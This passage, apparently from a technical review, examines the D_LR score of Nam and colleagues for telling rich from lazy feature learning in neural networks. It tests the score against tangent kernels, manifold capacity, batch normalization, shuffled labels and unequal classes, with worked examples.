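This result is weaker than it looks, because shrinking the weights cannot explain it alone. If the layers had no constant terms and each unit output either zero or its positive input, multiplying every weight by the same factor would only rescale the features and outputs. CKA does not depend on scale, so D_LR would have stayed at 0.59 there. The layers' constant terms probably caused the change. The part of the output that depends on the image is multiplied by the weights of every layer, so it shrinks much faster than the constants do, and the network gives nearly the same output for every image.

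If the outputs were exactly constant, the centred T_MP would be zero and CKA would be zero divided by zero. With a feature variance of about 10⁻¹⁷, the differences between outputs may well have been smaller than rounding error, in which case the score of 1.0 is a numerical artefact. The network had stopped distinguishing images, which is different from lazy learning.

S_init's fall to 0.20 correctly indicates that the features changed a lot. The score was wrong about rich training only if "rich" means that features change because the network is learning, rather than for any reason.

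### Smaller targets

Smaller targets make training lazier because fitting them requires less change in the features. The small linear network with weights a and b shows this. Its output is abz, its target is sz, and a² − b² stays constant during training. If training starts from a = 1 and b = 0, it ends with a² = (1 + √(1 + 4s²))/2. The strength of the feature, a², rises from 1 to 1.62 for s = 1, but only to 1.01 for s = 0.1.

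D_LR ranked the three values of α in the expected order, with differences much larger than the variation between repeated runs. This is better evidence than the weight-decay experiment because the three networks had the same architecture and fitted the same images perfectly. The curves are consistent with the score. As α rises, the network uses more features and its eigenvalues fall off more slowly.

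S_init stayed between 0.04 and 0.07 and did not follow α. Nam and colleagues explain that it cannot distinguish degrees of richness once the features have moved far from their starting point. But its low value at α = 20 does show that the final kernel had almost nothing in common with the initial one. So although this network counts as lazy by D_LR (0.56), it had replaced its initial features with a new set, which was still larger than necessary.

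The parameter norm hardly varied with α. It is a poor guide to whether training is rich because it depends heavily on the initial weights. In the small network with s = 1, rich training from equal weights with a product of 0.001 raises a² + b² from 0.002 to 2, while lazy training from weights of 10 and 0 leaves it at about 100. The rich network ends with the smaller norm even though its norm increases during training.

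NC1 moved in the wrong direction, falling from 23,000 to 810 as training became lazier. This is probably because Nam and colleagues added 10⁻⁴ to every eigenvalue of Σ_b before inverting it, for numerical stability. With ten classes, Σ_b has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues. A true pseudoinverse ignores within-class variance in all other directions, but the modified one multiplies it by 10,000. NC1 is therefore between about 6,700 and 11,500 times the total within-class variance in every column of the table. It mostly measures how large the features are, and networks with smaller targets had smaller features.

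The original NC1 does not depend on scale, since multiplying all the features by a constant changes both covariances by the same factor. A scale-free measure of collapse, such as the ratio of within-class to between-class variance, would probably have risen with α. When a network fits its training images perfectly, its outputs are constant on each class, so any feature variation that doesn't affect the outputs is variation within classes. D_LR and the ratio would then respond to much the same thing. The experiment therefore shows a fault in one way of computing NC1, not a general failure of collapse measures.

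### Rescaled outputs and grokking

In a related experiment in the 2024 version, Nam and colleagues multiplied the network's output by α and rescaled the loss to match. For squared error, this is the same as dividing the targets by α. They trained a four-layer network with 256 units per layer on 10,000 images of digits, using α = 1 and α = 100, and compared the results with those of a network in which they trained only the last layer.

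According to earlier work, training becomes lazy when α divided by the square root of the width exceeds 1. At α = 100 this ratio was 6.25, and the network did leave the minimum feature regime. But the effective dimension of its utilizations was only 18.7, much closer to the minimum of 10 for ten classes than to the 72.2 of the network with frozen features.

The network's width explains this. A last layer with 256 arbitrary features cannot fit 10,000 images, and the frozen network reached only 85 percent training accuracy. To fit the rest, a network this narrow has to change its features, whatever the value of α. So α influences how rich training is, but a large α does not guarantee lazy training.

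Grokking allows a test of the score without such a setting. The small transformer described earlier, which Nam and colleagues trained on 4,656 of the 9,312 possible divisions modulo 97, scored 0.51 at step 200 and 0.11 at step 3,000. Other researchers had already explained grokking as a change from lazy to rich training, but they often used accuracy to infer when the change happened. The drop in D_LR supports their explanation without relying on accuracy.

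Two readings cannot show whether the surplus features disappeared before accuracy improved or along with it. The first reading also doesn't establish that training had been lazy until then, because by step 200 the network might already have replaced its initial features with an equally large new set, as the digit network did at α = 20. Comparing the kernel at step 200 with the initial kernel would help settle this.

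### The score describes a state

The terms "rich" and "lazy" describe how a network learns. Nam and colleagues credit the idea to Chizat and colleagues, who contrasted rich training with the training of linear models, which approach the target exponentially. D_LR measures the network at a single moment, so it cannot distinguish two training histories that lead to the same state.

The small linear network shows this. In the table below, its target is the first direction with s = 1. The lazy networks start with weights 10 and 0 in each direction, and the rich networks start with equal weights whose product is 0.001.

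| Network | Feature strengths before | Feature strengths after | Final D_LR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction, lazy | 100 | 100.01 | 0 |
| One direction, rich | 0.001 | 1 | 0 |
| Two directions, lazy | 100 and 100 | 100.01 and 100 | 0.29 |
| Two directions, rich | 0.001 and 0.001 | 1 and less than 0.001 | about 0 |

With one direction, both networks score 0, although training barely changed the feature in one and made it a thousand times as strong in the other. With two directions, the score separates the networks, but only because the lazy one has a second feature that isn't needed for its output. D_LR detects laziness through the surplus features that lazy training fails to remove, so it can't detect laziness in a network that had no surplus features to begin with.

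A network with frozen features can therefore get a perfect score of 0. For example, we can freeze the features of a digit classifier that has reached neural collapse and attach a new last layer with random weights. The ten new outputs almost certainly span the same functions as the features, so by the definition of D_LR the network scores 0 before its first training step. Training the new layer is purely linear, and the score stays at 0 throughout.

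If the new layer instead has a single output that separates odd digits from even ones, it uses one of the nine equally strong directions, and the score is 1 − 1/√9 ≈ 0.67. Both cases use the same frozen features, so the difference in score comes entirely from the task.

High scores have no fixed meaning either. The untrained digit network scored 0.59. A convolutional network with only its last layer trained scored 0.51, and a fully connected one trained the same way scored 0.63. A VGG16 without batch normalization scored 0.66 even though all its layers were trained. A lazy network's score depends on its initial eigenvalues, width and number of outputs, so a final score is hard to interpret without the score at the start.

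The initial eigenvalues also provide a test of whether the features have changed. Let λ_1, λ_2, … be the eigenvalues of the centred feature covariance before training, in descending order. If the features never change, the best the outputs can do is to use the C − 1 strongest directions, so under the definition the score cannot fall below

D_min = 1 − (λ_1 + … + λ_{C−1}) / √((C − 1) Σ_k λ_k²).

For the coin example, with eigenvalues 4, 2 and 1 and a single output, this is 1 − 4/√21 ≈ 0.13, the same score as when the network's output was x_1. For 512 features with eigenvalues 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and ten classes, it is 0.26. If such a network ends with a score of 0.05, its features must have changed.

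A low score is good evidence of rich training if the network started from random features with a much higher minimum, but it is no evidence if the network started from features that were already trained. A higher score doesn't rule out rich training, because a network can change all its features and still score above the minimum.

### Rescaling a neuron

Another objection is that one can change the score without changing what the network computes. Consider a last layer with two neurons, whose activations h_1 and h_2 are uncorrelated and have mean zero and variance 1. The output is h_1, so the outgoing weight of the second neuron is zero. Now multiply the second neuron's activation by m, which one can do in many networks by multiplying its incoming weights by m. The output is still h_1, but the eigenvalues are now 1 and m², so

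D_LR = 1 − 1/√(1 + m⁴).

The score is 0.00005 for m = 0.1, 0.29 for m = 1 and 0.99 for m = 10, so the same function can look almost perfectly rich or almost perfectly lazy depending on m.

The score is less sensitive to rescaling neurons that the output uses. If the network had two outputs, h_1 and h_2, multiplying the second neuron by m and dividing its outgoing weight by m would raise the score from 0 to at most 1 − 1/√2 ≈ 0.29, because all the variance would still lie in the learned function space.

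The problem affects any measure that depends on feature strength. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe analyse the underlying separation between function and representation in deep linear networks.

The best reply is the one that Kornblith and colleagues gave for CKA, that gradient descent also depends on the strength of features. Suppose one resets the last layer of the two-neuron network to zero and trains it on a single example, where h_1 = h_2 = 1 and the label is 1. Gradient flow moves the weights in proportion to the activations, 1 and m, and the learned function is

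f = (h_1 + m²h_2)/(1 + m²).

With m = 0.1 the learned function is 99 percent h_1, and with m = 10 it is 99 percent h_2, although the two networks computed the same function before the reset. With unlimited data instead of one example, the coefficient on h_2 would approach its target at a rate of m², 10,000 times as fast for m = 10 as for m = 0.1. Nam and colleagues include strength in their measures because it affects both what a network learns and how fast.

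This justifies a measure that depends on strength, but only as a description of how the last layer would learn from now on. It doesn't show that the network with m = 0.1 had richer training, because an engineer could have set m by hand.

### Change in the tangent kernel

The most direct test of lazy training is to check whether the network still behaves like the linear model it resembled at the start, whose features are the rates at which the output changes with each weight θ_j. The kernel of that model is the tangent kernel,

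K(x, x′) = Σ_j (∂f(x)/∂θ_j)(∂f(x′)/∂θ_j).

If K stays fixed during training, the network learns exactly as a linear model would. For the small network with output abz, the two rates are bz and az, so K = (a² + b²)zz′. In the one-direction example, a² + b² goes from 100 to 100.02 in the lazy network and from 0.002 to 2 in the rich one. The tangent kernel separates the two networks that D_LR could not. (One has to compare the kernels' sizes as well as their shapes, since the CKA between the initial and final kernels is 1 in both cases.)

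The tangent kernel also gives the right answer for the frozen digit classifier, because when only the last layer trains, the rates are the last-layer features, which stay the same.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation. A ResNet18 has about 11 million weights, so for 1,000 images and ten outputs, the rates at which each output changes with each weight form a table of 110 billion numbers. The last-layer features for the same images fill a table of only 512,000. Nam and colleagues therefore used the last-layer kernel for S_init, although it can miss changes in earlier layers that leave the last-layer features much the same.

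The cause of a change in the tangent kernel cannot be identified from the change alone, since weight decay by itself would also change the kernel. Researchers therefore also measure the kernel's alignment with the labels, which rises if the change suits the task. But this makes the measure depend on the labels again, which Nam and colleagues wanted to avoid.

### The first step of training

Features can begin to move toward the target long before they become few. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, calculated what a single step of gradient descent does to the features in every layer of a very wide linear network. Before the step, the kernel in each layer is just the inner product of the inputs, x·x′/D, where D is the number of input dimensions. After a step with learning rate η on n examples (x_i, y_i), the kernel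 in layer ℓ is

x·x′/D + (η²d_ℓ/n²) g(x)g(x′), with g(x) = Σ_i y_i (x_i·x)/D.

The function g is large for inputs that resemble examples with large positive labels. The step therefore strengthens one direction, which already points toward the target, and leaves the others unchanged. The factor d_ℓ = ℓ(ℓ + 1)(2ℓ + 1)/6 equals 1, 5, 14 and 30 in the first four layers, so the effect is much stronger in later layers. Simulations of ten-layer networks matched the formula better as the networks got wider.

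D_LR can make such a change look like no learning. Suppose a layer has 1,000 equally strong directions, and a step makes one of them 11 times as strong. If the output uses only that direction, the score falls from 0.97 to 0.67. Anyone who saw only the final score would place this network among the untrained ones. S_init does no better, because the CKA between the two kernels is still 0.95. Subtracting the old kernel from the new one would show the change clearly, since the difference has a single nonzero eigenvalue.

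Atanasov and colleagues found that the tangent kernel of a deep linear network with small initial weights can align with the target early in training. Bhandarkar and Hanin cite this finding, and their own result shows how soon this kind of alignment can begin in the features.

An early change of this kind does not always improve predictions. Bhandarkar and Hanin fitted ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, to the features before and after the step. The predictions from the new features equal those from the old features multiplied by a constant of at least 1. Without the penalty, the two sets of predictions are identical. When the inputs vary equally in all directions, no combination of step size and penalty predicts better than the best ridge regression on the original features. The step can help when the inputs vary strongly in a direction that also matters for the target, because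 the multiplication then corrects some of the shrinkage caused by the penalty.

### The geometry of the classes

Chou and colleagues measure richness by how much easier the classes become to separate during training. They treat the feature vectors of each class as a cloud of points and fill in the space between them to get a solid shape, which they call a manifold. They then assign each class at random to one of two groups, project the features onto n random directions, and check whether a flat boundary through the origin can separate the groups. The manifold capacity is the number of classes divided by the number of random directions needed. If 100 classes need 200 directions, the capacity is 0.5. (The printed formula divides by the sum of the probabilities of success at each n, which would give easily separated classes a lower capacity. The sum should probably run over the probabilities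 of failure.)

A simple approximation relates the capacity to the shape of the classes:

capacity ≈ (1 + 1/R²)/D.

In this formula, the radius R is the size of the variation within a class relative to the distance of the class's centre from the origin, and D is the effective number of dimensions in which the class varies. With R = 1 and D = 10, the capacity is 0.2. A network can double this by halving D, or by shrinking R to about 0.58 with D unchanged. Networks that took either route would separate the classes equally well, but would have learned to do so in different ways. Chou and colleagues use such differences to identify stages and strategies of learning.

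To test capacity as a measure of richness, they varied a scale factor that makes the earlier layers learn faster relative to the last one. In a VGG-11 trained on CIFAR-10, the change in capacity followed this factor. They report that capacity tracked richness better than conventional measures in a wide range of settings. But they treat the factor as the true degree of richness, much as Nam and colleagues treat α, so neither test can show how a measure behaves when the scale factor or α doesn't match how much the features actually change, as happened in the 256-unit network at α = 100.

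Capacity also depends on the correct classes, and Chou and colleagues compute it from test images. If a network changes its features greatly to memorize random labels, the new features may not separate the true classes any better. Capacity would then change little, even though training was rich in Nam and colleagues' sense. Capacity is therefore less suitable for testing whether rich training improves predictions.

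It detects weak variation in the features within a class better than D_LR does. In the earlier example with 500 weak unused directions, the radius and dimension of the classes would show this spread, which barely affects the D_LR of 0.003.

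## What training choices do to the score, and whether fewer features generalize better

Nam and colleagues changed the architecture, number of training images, learning rate, weight decay and normalization of image classifiers, and recorded D_LR and accuracy each time. In most of these experiments, the networks with fewer features also predicted better. This relationship did not hold in other experiments, including some designed to break it.

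### Two architectures on the same images

The clearest contrast is between a ResNet18 and a four-layer fully connected network, both with 512 last-layer features and trained on CIFAR-10. Nam and colleagues followed them over 200 epochs. Before training, the ResNet18's outputs lay almost entirely on the first eigenfunction, which is close to constant. After one epoch, they lay mostly on the first ten eigenfunctions, and the network's score was close to 0.1. The fully connected network's score never came near 0.1. The scores below come from the ICLR version and the effective dimensions from the 2024 version.

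| After 200 epochs | ResNet18 | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|
| D_LR | 0.026 | 0.48 |
| Effective dimension of the eigenvalues | 10.5 | 129.9 |
| Effective dimension of the utilizations | 10.1 | 34.6 |

The fully connected network therefore had many more strong features than its outputs used, and its outputs used more than necessary. The features were also worse. Their total quality was below 0.5, so even the best last layer would have left more than half of the squared error on test images. The first ten eigenfunctions accounted for less than a quarter of the target.

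The architecture alone does not explain this, because a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits reached the minimum within a few epochs. Digits are centred and similar in shape, while CIFAR-10 shows animals and vehicles in many positions. A fully connected network has to learn each position separately, whereas a convolutional network applies the same weights across the whole image. That may be why the fully connected network's early layers could not build ten good features on CIFAR-10.

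### More training images

The number of training images has a large effect. Nam and colleagues trained the ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes. In the 2024 version of their paper, the network moved from the extended to the minimum feature regime between 1,000 and 5,000 images, and the test error began to fall faster at about the same point. The 2025 version puts that point near 1,000 images.

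Error often follows a power law in the number of examples n, proportional to n^(−β). With β = 0.2, doubling the data removes 13 percent of the error, and with β = 0.5 it removes 29 percent. For comparison, Nam and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process with the ResNet18's architecture, which amounts to an infinitely wide network whose features stay fixed. Its β hardly changed over the whole range. The ResNet18 started with a similar exponent and then switched to a larger one as D_LR fell.

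One explanation is that a network can fit a small training set without changing its features. A last layer with 512 features can fit a few hundred images on its own, but not 5,000. The results with data augmentation support this explanation. The random crops and flips that Nam and colleagues used can turn each image into 162 variants, which gives the network more to fit, and the score fell below 0.1 at a smaller n. If the width of the last layer sets the threshold, the score should fall at a larger n for a ResNet with 2,048 last-layer features, which would be easy to test.

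The number of weight updates may also affect the score. The networks trained for 200 epochs regardless of training set size, so the one with 1,000 images processed 200,000 images. With the full training set of 50,000, the score was below 0.1 after five epochs, or 250,000 images. The small-data network therefore trained for less than the full-data network needed to reach the minimum, and most of that training came after the learning rate was cut. Nam and colleagues report that the losses had converged, which is evidence against this explanation, but an experiment with the same number of updates for every n would settle it. They leave open whether the change in features causes the steeper curve.

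Estimation error is unlikely to have produced the effect. If the scores came from the training images alone, small samples would have made the networks trained on little data look richer than they were, which is the opposite of the reported pattern.

The threshold of about 1,000 doesn't seem to be general. *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) compared a Wide ResNet (a ResNet with more units per layer) with its own tangent kernel on CIFAR-10. The two had similar errors up to about 10,000 images. The architecture and baseline both differ from those of Nam and colleagues, so the results don't conflict, but neither number can be assumed to hold for another network.

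### Learning rate and weight decay

The 2024 version compares three learning rates for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100. The lowest left the network in the extended feature regime and gave the worst accuracy. The other two led to the minimum regime, and the middle one was slightly more accurate than the highest. So the score would have helped rule out the lowest rate but not choose between the other two.

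With infinitely small steps, the learning rate only rescales time. The difference must therefore come from the finite size of the steps or from stopping training before the slowest changes were complete. In the second case, the low-rate network would be more unfinished than lazy, and training it longer at the same rate would show whether this happened.

In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, stronger weight decay was associated with a lower score and better accuracy. It made the first ten eigenvalues more equal, which raises the participation ratio R in the formula for D_LR. The network reached the minimum regime even without weight decay, so the low-rank bias does not depend on weight decay, although the proof of collapse by Jacot and colleagues relies on it.

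Weight decay could lower the score even if training were otherwise lazy. The lazy linear network with two directions fitted its target with the first, and it scored 0.29 because the second stayed just as strong. Weight decay would shrink the second direction exponentially, while the loss would keep the first from disappearing. The score would slowly drift to 0, long after the network had lazily fitted its target. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of how a network first learned the task if it was trained with weight decay.

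The ICLR version reports the variation between repeated runs for D_LR but not for accuracy. The gap of 0.45 between the ResNet18 and the fully connected network is far too large to be due to chance. The effect of weight decay could be due to chance, because both networks being compared are already near the minimum. The 2024 version describes changes within the minimum regime as generally quite small, and confirming such a small difference requires several runs per setting, for accuracy as well as for the score.

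### Batch normalization

Batch normalization has the largest effect. It rescales each unit's activations to mean 0 and variance 1 over a small batch of images, then applies a learned scale and shift. Nam and colleagues trained a VGG16 on CIFAR-100 with and without it.

| VGG16 on CIFAR-100 | Test accuracy | D_LR |
|---|---|---|
| With batch normalization | 72.0% | 0.073 |
| Without | 21.7% | 0.66 |

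With 10,000 test images, the sampling error of either accuracy is below half a percentage point. The difference of 0.59 in the score is more than half the score's range. Nam and colleagues present the observation that batch normalization promotes rich dynamics as new. Researchers already knew that batch normalization greatly improves this network's accuracy.

However, the two networks did not fit their training data equally well. According to the 2024 version, neither VGG16 nor ResNet18 reached 99 percent training accuracy on CIFAR-100 within 600 epochs without batch normalization, so Nam and colleagues trained them for 1,200 epochs and stopped at 94 percent. Part of the difference in score may come from this unfinished training. The effect also depends on the task. On CIFAR-10, the VGG16 reached the minimum feature regime with or without batch normalization, and adding it only made the first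 ten eigenvalues somewhat flatter.

Another worry is that batch normalization might lower the score simply by evening out the scale of the features. This rescaling lowers the score when the outputs use all the features and raises it when they ignore the weaker ones. As in the two-neuron example, the last layer can undo the rescaling by adjusting its weights, so the network would have learned nothing new.

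In the VGG16 this cannot happen directly, because the fully connected layers at the end have no batch normalization, so nothing rescales the last-layer features. It could still happen indirectly, since more even features in the convolutional layers may lead to more even features at the end. In a ResNet18 the last normalization comes just before the final features, so the objection is stronger.

The score of 0.66 does not show how much of the difference is due to scale. If all the variance of the features lay in the learned function space, a participation ratio of about 11, instead of the ideal 99, would produce this score. A large number of surplus features could also produce it. The utilization curve suggests that surplus features explain at least part of the difference, because the outputs used the first 100 eigenfunctions with batch normalization but many more without it. Splitting CKA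 into its two factors would show how much each explanation contributes.

### Labels written into the pixels

All these comparisons favour networks with fewer features, but Nam and colleagues built a counterexample, a dataset in which rich training does harm. They took images of handwritten digits and used the first ten pixels to encode a label, which was correct in the training images but random in the test images. A network could fit the training set using the digit, the encoded label, or both.

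One experiment compared two trained copies of a four-layer fully connected network. The rich copy, with all layers trained, classified 10.0 percent of the test images correctly. The lazy copy, with only its last layer trained, classified 74.4 percent correctly.

A network that uses only the code is right when the random label matches the digit, which is one time in ten. If the rich network had used the digit to classify just 5 percent of the test images, and had classified those correctly, its accuracy would have been 14.5 percent. So it must have made almost no use of the digits.

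The curves show that the rich network's outputs used only the first ten eigenfunctions, and its eigenvalues dropped sharply after the tenth, as expected in rich training. But on the test images these ten eigenfunctions had almost no quality, because they followed a code that was no longer related to the digit. The lazy network's outputs used all its features. The code occupies only ten of the 784 pixels, so most of the variation in a set of random features comes from the rest of the image, and the last layer had to rely on that variation. Rich training could strengthen the features' response to the code until they responded to little else.

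This failure is a special case because the test images come from a different distribution than the training images. On new images with correct codes, the rich network would have been right almost every time. If Nam and colleagues had kept the correct codes in the test set and replaced the digits with noise, the ranking would almost certainly have been reversed. The experiment therefore shows that a network with few features depends heavily on the cue it has learned to use. Whether this helps or hurts depends on whether the cue still works when the network is used. Real datasets contain such cues too, for example when most photographs of boats also show water.

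### Shuffled labels

Shuffled labels break the link without any trick in the test set. Nam and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with none, 10 percent or all of the training labels shuffled. D_LR stayed near 0.03 throughout. Test accuracy was 95.0 percent with the correct labels and 9.5 percent, about what guessing would give, when all labels were shuffled. (The 2025 version says that the training set had 10,000 images, but 95.0 percent is the kind of accuracy that a ResNet18 gets from all 50,000, so the number may be wrong.)

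In all three networks, the first ten eigenfunctions accounted for the outputs and were much stronger than the rest. The networks differed only in the quality of these eigenfunctions. A network trained on random labels still maps the training images of each "class" to one point, but these classes mix frogs with trucks, so it may map a new image of a frog to any of the ten points.

This outcome is expected because two networks that have collapsed on the same training images, one with true labels and one with random labels, both score exactly 0 on those images. No function of D_LR on training images could therefore predict high accuracy for one network and low accuracy for the other.

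The two networks might score differently on test images. If the features of new images scatter between the ten points in one network but stay close to them in the other, the first network will have more variance outside its learned function space. Computing the score on test images still requires no labels, so it would be worth checking whether the score can be used to distinguish memorization from learning.

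### Two strides of one ResNet18

A third comparison uses correct labels and an ordinary test set, which is closer to normal practice than training on random labels. Nam and colleagues trained two versions of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 that differ in the stride of the first convolution, the number of pixels the filter moves at each step. The first convolution and the pooling step after it reduce a 32 × 32 pixel image to an 8 × 8 grid with a stride of 2, and to a 16 × 16 grid with a stride of 1.

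The network with stride 2 had the lower score and a sharper drop in the eigenvalues after the tenth, but it was clearly less accurate, at about 80 percent. Nam et al. say this accuracy is normal for the design, which He et al. originally proposed and which suits large photographs. On small ones, it discards detail before the later layers can use it. The remaining detail is enough to fit the training images with ten features, so utilization and the eigenvalues look excellent, but those ten features have lower quality on test images than with stride 1.

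Greedy layerwise training gave a similar result. This method trains the first layer with a temporary classifier on top, freezes it, and then does the same for the next layer. A ResNet18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 was about as close to the minimum as one trained normally, and its cumulative utilization was almost identical, but its total quality and accuracy were lower.

The stride comparison is the most relevant of these results for practice, because someone choosing an architecture by its score would have picked the worse one. Nam and colleagues point out that the score could still be useful for choosing other settings once the stride is fixed.

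### Quality and accuracy in a rich network

Quality explains all of these failures, but it does so partly because it is close to being another name for accuracy. Suppose a ten-class network has only ten features, and on each test image it outputs exactly 1 for the class it predicts and 0 for the others. Suppose also that the ten classes are equally common, both among the labels and among the predictions. The functions √10 f*_i form a suitable basis of the target function space, and √10 f̂_j of the learned function space. Their inner product is

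10 × P(true class i and predicted class j) = P(predicted j | true i).

Since the first ten eigenfunctions span the learned function space, cumulative quality is the sum of the squares of these numbers, divided by 10. If the network has accuracy a and spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, this gives

Π*(10) = a² + (1 − a)²/9.

An accuracy of 95 percent corresponds to a quality of 0.90, and an accuracy of 80 percent to 0.64. Guessing gives 0.10, which is the contribution of the constant function. Under these conditions, quality adds no information beyond accuracy. Computing it also requires the same labelled test images, so it cannot be used to forecast accuracy.

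If total quality is well above the quality of the first ten eigenfunctions, then weaker features contain information that the outputs don't use but a new last layer could. Nam and colleagues found little such information in a ResNet18 trained on 10, 20 or 100 classes of CIFAR-100. In each case, the first C eigenfunctions had almost all of the total quality, although the total fell as the number of classes grew.

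Quality is more informative when measured before a network has been trained for the task. Nam and colleagues used three ResNet18s as starting points for CIFAR-10: one trained on ImageNet photographs, one trained on handwritten digits and one with random weights. The ImageNet features had the highest total quality and the digit features the lowest, below even the random ones. Accuracy followed the same order when they trained only a new last layer, which is almost guaranteed because that amounts to linear regression on those features. But the order was also the same after they trained all the layers, when most of the original features had changed, so in this case quality predicted a result that doesn't follow from its definition. With three starting points, this evidence is only suggestive.

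### The debate about feature learning and generalization

The idea that few features should help goes back at least to research on neural collapse. Collapse spreads the class means as far apart as possible, which maximizes the margin between each class and the boundary around it. A wide margin usually makes a classifier more robust to small changes in its input. The 2024 version by Nam and colleagues cites this argument in favour of the minimum feature regime.

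In 2022, *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* had already exposed a gap in this argument, which is that collapse describes only the training images. A wide margin between ten points in feature space doesn't help if the earlier layers send a new image to the wrong point. Nam and colleagues accepted in 2024 that the same objection applies to their own measure, but noted that the minimum regime was associated with better accuracy in most of their experiments.

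Göring and colleagues extend the objection to feature learning in general. They distinguish its strength, meaning how much the features change, from the quality of the result. For the latter they propose the feature learning gap, which is the error of the network's initial tangent kernel minus the error of the trained network, both with the same m training examples:

Δ(m) = error of the kernel − error of the network.

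On one of the tasks, the networks' errors were lower than the kernels' by orders of magnitude after about 1,000 examples. The task uses staircase functions such as x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3, in which each term multiplies the previous one by a new variable. A network can learn x_1 first and then build on it. A kernel that treats all inputs alike gives these products no more weight than others with the same number of variables, and with 30 inputs there are 4,060 products of three variables.

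The gap measures how much the change in features reduced the error, so it depends on how well the initial kernel does and can be a poor measure of how useful the features are. If the kernel's error is 0.30 and the network's is 0.10, the gap is 0.20. If the errors are 0.05 and 0.04, the gap is only 0.01, even though the second network has the lower error.

Göring and colleagues tested measures of strength by comparing networks trained on true labels with networks trained on shuffled ones. The first measure was 1 minus the CKA between the tangent kernels before and after training. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, it was much the same for both. For a fully connected network on staircase functions, it rose at about 3,000 examples with true labels but not with shuffled ones. This difference disappeared when they multiplied the network's output by 100, even though doing so barely affected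 how well the network generalized.

The second measure, which is closely related to D_LR, is the smallest k at which cumulative utilization exceeds 0.95. It failed to separate true from shuffled labels both for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and for the staircase functions. A third kind of measure captures how far each unit's weights point in a direction not shared with other units in the layer. It differed somewhat between true and shuffled labels in the first layer, but in the last layer it was a poor predictor of test loss, which ranged from 6.4 with shuffled labels to 0.0000002 with true ones.

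Five of the six people who wrote this paper also worked on the one by Nam and colleagues, so it is more an extension of the same research than an independent check. The comparison with shuffled labels shows that strong feature learning is not enough for good predictions, but it does not show that the strength of feature learning is unrelated to accuracy among networks trained on correct labels, the case that matters when tuning a network.

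The evidence for that case is mixed. The results for learning rate, weight decay, batch normalization and training-set size suggest a positive relationship, while the stride comparison suggests a negative one. Nam and colleagues also cite work by Petrini and colleagues, who found that fully connected networks can generalize better with lazy training when the target function is smooth. An average of many weak features approximates such a target better than a few specialized features do.

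### How well the score predicts accuracy

The 36 small ResNets that Canatar and Pehlevan trained give a rough idea of the size of the relationship. These networks nearly fitted their training images, so D_LR on those images should be close to 1 minus the CKA with the labels. The correlation of 0.53 between that CKA and test accuracy therefore implies a correlation of about −0.53 for D_LR, which would account for about 28 percent of the variation in accuracy. (The higher correlation on test images doesn't carry over, because there the outputs and the labels differ.)

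A correlation of this size is useful for diagnosing a network's problems but too weak for choosing the best network. If a network has a high score and poor accuracy, like the VGG16 without batch normalization, its early layers have probably failed to build the features the task needs, and a higher learning rate, normalization or more data may help. A network with a low score and poor accuracy, like the ResNet18 with stride 2, already uses few features, but they are the wrong ones. Lowering its score further would not help. Possible causes are mislabelled images, misleading cues in the training data, or an architecture that discards detail.

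## Unequal classes, large vocabularies and inner layers

In most of these experiments, the classes were equally common, the network had more last-layer features than classes, and a linear layer turned the features directly into outputs. One can still compute D_LR if any of these conditions fails, but a low score may then mean something else, and in language models it means the opposite of what it usually does.

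### Outputs of different sizes

T_MP has the same strength in every direction that the outputs use (apart from the constant). If the outputs differ in size, the difference has to come from somewhere, and it can come from the features or from the last layer's weights. Nam and colleagues express this as

a_k = w_k ‖φ_k‖,

where a_k is the size of the output in direction k, ‖φ_k‖ is the size of the feature in that direction and w_k is the last-layer weight on it. (These a_k are not the constants in T_MP.) The eigenvalue is ‖φ_k‖².

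Suppose a network has two uncorrelated outputs of sizes 4 and 1. The three networks below compute exactly the same outputs.

| Network | Feature sizes | Weights | Eigenvalues | D_LR, definition | D_LR, recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal features | 1 and 1 | 4 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Balanced | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 | 4 and 1 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Equal weights | 4 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 16 and 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

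None of them has a surplus feature, yet their scores range from 0 to 0.25. The practical recipe also ranks them in the opposite order to the definition.

Weight decay favours the balanced network. For a fixed product w_k‖φ_k‖, the sum w_k² + ‖φ_k‖² is smallest when the two factors are equal. Over both directions, the total is 10 for the balanced network and 19 for each of the others. In a two-layer linear network with uncorrelated inputs of equal strength, weight decay penalizes exactly this sum, because the size of a feature equals the size of the first-layer weight that produces it.

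With more layers, balancing shifts more of the difference into the features. In a linear network with N layers, each layer contributes a factor of a_k^(1/N), so the feature has size a_k^((N−1)/N). With four layers, the eigenvalues are 8 and 1 and the score is 0.21. The score approaches 0.25 as N grows. A deeper network would therefore count as lazier under the definition, even though all these networks have the minimum number of features.

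### Rare classes

Unequal class sizes have a similar effect, because the mean square of a class's target function is the class's share of the images, which is small for a rare class. If five classes each made up 19 percent of the images and another five each made up 1 percent, the points of two rare classes would have to lie about 4.4 times as far apart as the points of two common ones for the features to match T_MP.

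Training tends to do the reverse. Nam and colleagues cite Fang and colleagues (2021) on minority collapse, in which the last-layer weight vectors of the rare classes merge when the imbalance is strong enough, so the network no longer distinguishes those classes from one another.

D_LR can give a better score to the merged network. Suppose one network places the ten classes at equal distances and classifies all its training images correctly. The centred covariance of its features has four eigenvalues of 0.19, one of 0.019 and four of 0.01, so the closed form gives a score of 0.28. The merged network places the five common classes and a single point for all the rare ones at equal distances, and its covariance has four eigenvalues of 0.19 and one of 0.057. Its outputs are identical for the five rare classes, so the outputs as a whole span only five directions besides the constant, and the score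 is 0.05. The merged network still classifies 96 percent of the training images correctly, because it errs only on rare classes.

Total quality on the training images shows the problem, because it is 0.6 for the merged features, which span six of the ten dimensions of the target function space, and 1 for the other network. Cumulative power would hardly show it. That measure weights each direction by the size of the target in that direction, and it would reach 0.96.

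### More outputs than features

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Each token in its vocabulary is a class. A model might have 50,000 tokens but only 4,096 features in its last layer, so the outputs cannot all be independent.

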